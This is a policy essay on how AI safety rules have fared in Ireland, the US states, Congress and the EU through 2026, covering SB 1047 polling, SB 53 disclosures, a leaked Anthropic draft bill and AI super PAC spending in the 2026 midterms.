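Ireland has more experience than almost any other country of turning a citizens' assembly's advice into law, and its parliament's committee on AI wants another assembly, on AI, digitalization and technology. This was one of 85 recommendations the committee made in December 2025, according to SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report* (2025). When parliament discussed the report in February, the committee's chair, Malcolm Byrne, also asked for public information campaigns so that everyone could take part in the debate. The junior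 minister for AI, Niamh Smyth, called a "civic open discussion" a "really good idea" but did not commit the government to an assembly (Oireachtas, 2026).

The committee repeated its request in June 2026. Its vice chair, James Geoghegan, whose party is in government, argued that earlier assemblies had "generated real momentum for action" (Fine Gael, *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A week later the prime minister, Micheál Martin, told parliament he had proposed a forum for the government, unions and employers to discuss AI's effects on work. He announced the forum in October (The Irish Times, *AI will not bring about ‘displacement’ in public service, says Taoiseach*, 2026). The same week, he was planning a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair (The Irish Times, *Taoiseach to chair new Cabinet AI committee*, 2026). In November Geoghegan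 was still calling for an assembly (The Irish Times, *Fine Gael considers ‘AI dividend tax credit’ for businesses*, 2026).

So far the government has preferred to consult organized interests and its own ministers. Unions and employers know a lot about work, but nobody chose them to represent people whose main worry about AI is a cyberattack. The government may also be wary after the defeats of 2024. Martin explained in the Oireachtas' *Dáil Éireann debate. Question 3* (2025) that both houses of parliament have to pass resolutions to set up an assembly. As of May 2024, an earlier government had still not held one of the four assemblies it had promised, according to the Oireachtas (2024).

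If Ireland holds an AI assembly, its members will have less power than those who considered abortion. The constitution doesn't mention AI, so their advice would probably not lead to a referendum, and most voters would have no reason to study it. Ireland can decide how to staff its AI regulator, what to teach in schools and how to help people who lose their jobs. But the main duties on companies that build the most capable models come from the EU's AI Act, which Ireland cannot change alone.

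## How AI safety policy has held up so far

Rules for advanced AI are only about three years old, and politicians have already revoked, vetoed, narrowed or postponed several of them.

| Measure | Adopted | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| President Biden's executive order | October 2023 | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| California's SB 1047 | The legislature passed it in August 2024 | The governor vetoed it in September 2024 |
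| California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | September 2025 | It took effect in January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | The governor had it narrowed; it takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | 2024 | They took effect on schedule in August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | 2024 | The EU postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028 |

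Public ignorance could have contributed to any of the setbacks, but most of them also have a more direct explanation.

### Washington and the states

Biden's order required companies training the largest models to notify the government and share their safety test results. Trump revoked it on his first day in office, along with dozens of Biden's other orders. The Republican platform had promised this, but AI was a minor issue in the 2024 campaign. Trump could revoke the order on his own, which is enough to explain why it didn't last. The AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up at about the same time, survived even though few voters are likely to have heard of it. Trump's officials took "safety" out of its name in June 2025, but it kept testing models.

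State laws are harder to remove, because Congress has to pass a law to override them. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have banned state regulation of AI for ten years. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who voted for the bill, said afterward that she hadn't known the ban was in it. A week after the House vote, Common Sense Media, which was campaigning against the ban, reported in *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) that voters of both parties opposed it. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

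Opposition to the ban was less complete than that margin suggests. Senator Ted Cruz, the ban's main champion, voted with the majority after a compromise collapsed and he was bound to lose. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had objected to losing their states' powers, and musicians and children's groups had lobbied against it too. These were the kind of organized defenders Patashnik thought a reform needs. Most voters probably never heard of the ban, though the polls helped its opponents argue that supporting it would be unpopular.

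Supporters of preemption then tried and failed to add it to a defense bill, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The 2025 ban would have overridden state laws without adding federal rules. A June 2026 draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan improved on it by combining a three-year override with federal rules. One safety group still thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

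In July the two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill drawn from the broader package (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It would require the largest developers to publish how they manage risks, undergo independent audits and report incidents (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). In return, the states would lose their own laws on the subject, much as Vermont lost its GM labels. But as of mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). So far, gridlock has protected the state laws at least as well as public opinion has, but it has also prevented a stronger federal law.

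### Rival polls on SB 1047

SB 1047, a California bill, would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write safety plans, undergo audits and be able to shut their models down. It would also have let the state's attorney general sue a developer whose model caused or threatened a catastrophe. Few Californians knew much about the bill, so pollsters had to describe it before asking whether people supported it. Supporters outnumbered opponents in some polls and trailed them in others, depending on the description.

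The first poll below is the *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) by AIPI, a group that favored the bill. The second is Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024), which the California Chamber of Commerce promoted in opposing the bill. The third comes from AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it*, and AIPI agreed on the poll's wording with Dean Ball, a researcher skeptical of AI regulation.

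| Date (2024) | What people read about the bill | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 9 | It would require safety tests and create liability for catastrophic harm. Arguments from both sides | 59% | 20% |
| August 9–12 | It would create a state agency and could fine small startups tens of millions of dollars. Arguments against only | 28% | 46% |
| September 13–14 | It would require safety protocols and audits and create a state board. Arguments from both sides | 62% | 25% |

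The Chamber's poll was the least fair. The American Prospect, which obtained the wording in August 2024, pointed out that the bill covered only models costing more than $100 million to train, so it's hard to see which "small startup companies" would have paid the fines. The Chamber told the magazine that the question came directly from the bill's language. The previous question also included the claim that AI could create up to 11 million jobs in California within five years, which is more than half the number the state had.

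The wording of AIPI's July poll also favored AIPI's side, because the main question did not mention a new regulator. When a later question did, 53% supported creating one, compared with 74% who supported requiring safety measures.

The same survey shows how a questionnaire can produce opinions that people don't hold. Asked whether Governor Gavin Newsom should sign the bill, 34% were not sure. Two questions later, people had to say whether the bill was too aggressive, not aggressive enough or just right. Nearly everyone answered, and 60% chose "just right". The published results list no "not sure" answers for that question, and people without an opinion often pick the middle option.

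The September poll is the best evidence that Californians liked the idea of the bill, because both sides had agreed on its wording. But supporters' lead shrank during the survey, from 37 points on the first question to 26 when people chose between the two sides' arguments and 15 when they chose between lists of the bill's backers and critics. The critics included Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic former Speaker of the House, and the backers included Elon Musk. The share siding with the bill was 18 points lower among Democrats on the question with the lists than on the first question, and 6 points lower among Republicans. The questions were different, so this doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind, but it's what we would expect if Democrats were taking a cue from Pelosi.

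Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He probably risked little with voters. In AIPI's July survey, 47% said their state representative's support for the bill would make no difference to their vote, while 38% said it would make them more likely to vote for the representative and 16% less likely.

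False beliefs about the bill may have mattered more among the people who were following it. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) says people called it everything from "light-touch" to "authoritarian", and argues that misdescriptions of the text influenced its final amendments. Opponents also cited federal policy, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) urged a veto partly on the grounds that the bill would duplicate federal efforts. Less than four months after the veto, Trump revoked the executive order at the center of those efforts.

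### The laws that passed

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, also by state senator Scott Wiener. It left out SB 1047's mandatory audits, shutdown requirement and liability for catastrophes, and mainly requires developers to disclose information. SB 53 passed with much less public argument than SB 1047 had attracted, which suggests that attention is not what AI safety laws need most. Its narrower content is probably the main reason it passed, since companies had less reason to fight it and Anthropic endorsed it.

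New York weakened parts of its RAISE Act before it became law. The bill lawmakers passed in June 2025 banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it in December only after lawmakers accepted a rewrite that dropped the ban, cut the maximum fine to $3 million and followed California's law closely. New York is still stricter than California on incident reporting, since companies must report within 72 hours instead of 15 days.

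In an earlier poll, 84% of New York voters supported the RAISE Act. A voter who heard in December that Governor Hochul had signed it would have had no reason to complain, and would have had to compare two long legal texts to learn what had changed. Support for the bill by name did little to protect its contents. Hochul may have had good reasons for wanting New York's rules to match California's, including the risk that differing state laws would encourage Congress to override them all.

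### Who reads the disclosures

SB 53 requires large AI developers to disclose some information to the public and some only to officials. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and a shorter report whenever they release a new frontier model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Starting in 2027, the public will get an annual summary of incidents without company names. Companies can black out trade secrets and anything that would endanger security.

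In Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), 89% of respondents wanted companies to publish safety test results for their most powerful systems, though probably far fewer would read them. Most readers of a frontier framework are likely to be researchers, journalists, rival companies and campaigners.

A few careful readers may be enough to catch a developer breaking its commitments. The law lets the attorney general penalize a developer for breaking its own framework, so anyone who compares what a company promised with what it did can point out a possible breach. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a small watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said the wording was ambiguous. Almost nobody outside the industry could have spotted the alleged breach, but the group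 would have had much less evidence without the disclosure requirement.

The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described this kind of supervision in 1984. Legislators can inspect an agency's work themselves, like a police patrol, or make it easy for affected people to complain, like installing fire alarms. They thought legislators generally preferred fire alarms, which took less of their time and let them take credit for responding. This approach still depends on someone being able to notice a problem, and under SB 53 outsiders can observe much less of the internal models than of the released ones.

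An American pollution law gives some reason for optimism. Since the late 1980s, factories have had to report their releases of certain toxic chemicals. Few residents look up the figures, but journalists and investors do. James Hamilton found in 1995 that when the government first published them, the listed companies lost an average of $4.1 million in market value that day. But pounds of chemicals are easy to compare, whereas under SB 53 each developer chooses its own risk thresholds and describes them in its own words, so journalists would struggle to rank developers by risk.

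### Delay and a new ban in Europe

The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems by either 12 or 16 months, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). But it also banned "nudification" apps, which make fake naked pictures of real people, and AI-generated sexual images of children. The ban has applied since December 2.

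Around the turn of the year, a scandal broke out when users of the social network X had Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, produce sexualized pictures of women and children. Within months, European lawmakers had added a ban on such AI-generated pictures to a bill originally meant to loosen the rules. People didn't need to know anything about image generators to be disgusted by the pictures or to understand a ban.

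The changes to the Act don't consistently favour rules against visible harms over technical duties. The delayed rules for high-risk systems cover software that screens job applicants, marks exams or decides who gets a loan, and people notice being refused a job or a loan. Lawmakers also gave companies a few extra months to start marking the output of existing image and text generators, although deepfakes are among the most visible harms AI causes. The duties for general-purpose models kept their original date, although they are some of the most technical in the Act. They are also the ones most relevant to catastrophic risk.

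Unfinished standards explain the pattern somewhat better. The high-risk duties are general, and companies were supposed to show that they complied by following detailed standards. European standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline, and many governments were late in naming the authorities that would enforce the rules. By contrast, a ban on nudification apps doesn't need a standard, and independent experts finished drafting a code of practice for the general-purpose model duties in July 2025.

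Industry pressure is also a plausible explanation. That same month, executives of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause. The European Commission said there would be no pause, but in November it proposed one for the high-risk duties. The Trump administration had also been attacking Europe's technology rules. Almost nobody lobbies for nudification apps, while the high-risk duties affect banks, hospitals, employers and manufacturers across the continent.

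These explanations overlap because companies can contribute to the delay they then cite as a reason for more time. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business lobbying, found in 2025 that more than half the members of the committee writing the AI standards came from companies or consultancies. If the standards are ready by December 2027 and lawmakers postpone the duties again, unfinished standards can't be the reason.

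Public knowledge probably had little to do with the delay in either case, because few Europeans had heard of the AI Act.

### The Anthropic draft

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety law that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The company told Politico that the draft reflected proposals it had been promoting since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Critics objected mainly to the details of the legal text, which the public hadn't seen.

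Anthropic's leaked draft bill let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, explains that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court and no other agency could suspend a model. Independent evaluators would check the models, and the companies could pay them if payment didn't depend on the result.

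Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act and collected the objections of several specialists:

- Evaluators could certify themselves, without a license. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits.
- The court had to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noticed that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of *not* blocking it.
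- Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft would override state laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act. It would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.
- The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe, so strengthening the rules would take another act of Congress.

Hashim also says the draft deals better than the FRONTIER Act with companies' security, models that escape control and the risks of automated AI research. Anthropic's head of federal affairs soon said that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. In December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged mistakes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), he said that some congressional offices had asked for the text, that his team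 had gone beyond its intended task, and that he had not read the document himself.

In this case, informed advocates did some of what an informed public is supposed to do. Within four days, a handful of lawyers and writers found clauses that few voters would have understood and got a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars to promise changes. Culpepper's account of quiet politics implies that business would win easily on a question this technical.

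But the advocates depended on a leak. They also had unusual leverage over Anthropic, which has built its reputation on safety and recruits many people who care about it. A company without that reputation could have ignored them. The advocates won a promise to revise one part of a draft that had no sponsor in Congress. The rules on evaluators and on blocking models were left for possible later proposals.

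No one elected these advocates either. Most Americans might agree with Calvin about the missing clause, but they might also want a court to protect useful products from an overcautious government. Lafont would ask what grounds people have to think that the advocates share their priorities. They have some on this issue, since 81% of respondents in Verasight's survey said the government should have the authority to block an AI system found to pose a risk, which is roughly what the advocates were defending.

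### AI in the 2026 midterms

AI became an election issue in 2026. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who put AI among their top five priorities for the president and Congress rose from 7% in December 2025 to 21% in October, compared with 61% for the cost of living. The share wanting more regulation rose by only six points over the same period, to 66%, so most of the people who began to care about the issue had probably wanted more regulation already.

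Two networks of super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI regulation. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president and the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts total spending by AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

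Their largest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, who ran in a Democratic primary for a New York City House seat in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores said the spending had drawn more attention to AI as an issue, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). California insurers' advertising in 1988 similarly drew attention to the measure they were trying to defeat.

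After the primaries, both networks became cautious. A few days before the election, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Observers told him the companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centers. Culpepper wrote that voters influence governments when governments think voters are watching, and AI donors also seem to have thought voters were watching.

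The biggest exception was South Carolina, where Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4 million to $5 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline." On the same night, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) found that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI money had lost nine of the first 12 competitive races called. These results support only limited conclusions, because most of that money came from cryptocurrency companies, including more than $64 million in Ohio, and some of the losers had support from AI's critics. Public First spent $960,000 in a primary on an Alabama Republican who then lost, and it also helped defeat a Republican congressman in Colorado.

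Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it was published were AI "boosters" on its own scorecard. To judge that figure, we would need to know how many of the winners were also boosters. If 80% of all House Republicans were boosters, we would expect about 12 in a random group of 15, so 13 would be unremarkable. Voters were also angry about prices and corruption, so many of these Republicans might have lost whatever their position on AI.

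The campaign was also more about data centers than about AI safety. Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertising against data centers, according to Newsweek, which is more than AI super PACs spent in total. Someone who voted against a data center because of her electricity bill hasn't said whether the government should test models before release. But her representative may still conclude that siding with AI companies is risky, so anger about data centers could protect a safety law she has never heard of.

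AI safety could also become more partisan. Republicans and Democrats in Congress had similar average scores for safety and regulation on Newsweek's scorecard, but they differed sharply on data centers. A Verasight experiment suggests how party cues might work. The pollster asked people whether AI companies should have to transfer half their stock to a public fund, and told a randomly chosen group that the idea came from Senator Bernie Sanders. Naming him lowered Republican support from 59% to 48%. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) reports that most Republicans still said before the election that the government was doing too little to regulate AI. That could change if they come to see regulation as a Democratic cause.

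### Too few cases to isolate a cause

Public knowledge can't explain why SB 53 became law and SB 1047 didn't, or why the EU kept one set of duties on schedule and postponed another, because the public knew very little in every case. All these measures might have done better if people had known more, but we can't test that without a well-informed electorate for comparison.

Public attention varied, but so did other things that could explain the outcomes. SB 1047 got more attention than SB 53, but it also required more of companies. Attention to AI rose during 2026 while models were becoming more capable and their failures more alarming, so lawmakers may have been responding to the failures rather than to the attention. Causation can also run the other way, since the public often hears about a law only because someone is trying to block or repeal it.

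The cases aren't independent either. California's governor vetoed one bill and signed its successor, and New York copied much of that law. The cases also leave out bills that died in committee, where public inattention may have mattered most.

There has also been too little time. Suppose each AI safety law had a 10% chance of repeal every year. Five laws would all survive their first year with a probability of

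0.9⁵ ≈ 59%.

If each law had a 10% chance of failing every year, the chance that five laws would all survive a year would be about 59%. If the yearly chance of failing were only 2%, it would be about 90%. Seeing five laws survive for a year would therefore tell us little about which rate applied, and SB 53 has been in force for just 11 months. The difference would be clearer over 20 years, when a law would have a 12% chance of surviving at the higher rate and a 67% chance at the lower one.

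Experiments could answer this sooner. In 2008 the political scientists Daniel Butler and David Nickerson polled people in New Mexico about a spending proposal and sent a randomly chosen half of the state's lower house the results from their own districts. The legislators who received the results were more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. Researchers could do the same before a vote on overriding state AI laws. They could also explain to voters in some randomly chosen districts what the override would remove, to test whether legislators pay more attention to opinions their constituents have had a chance to think about.
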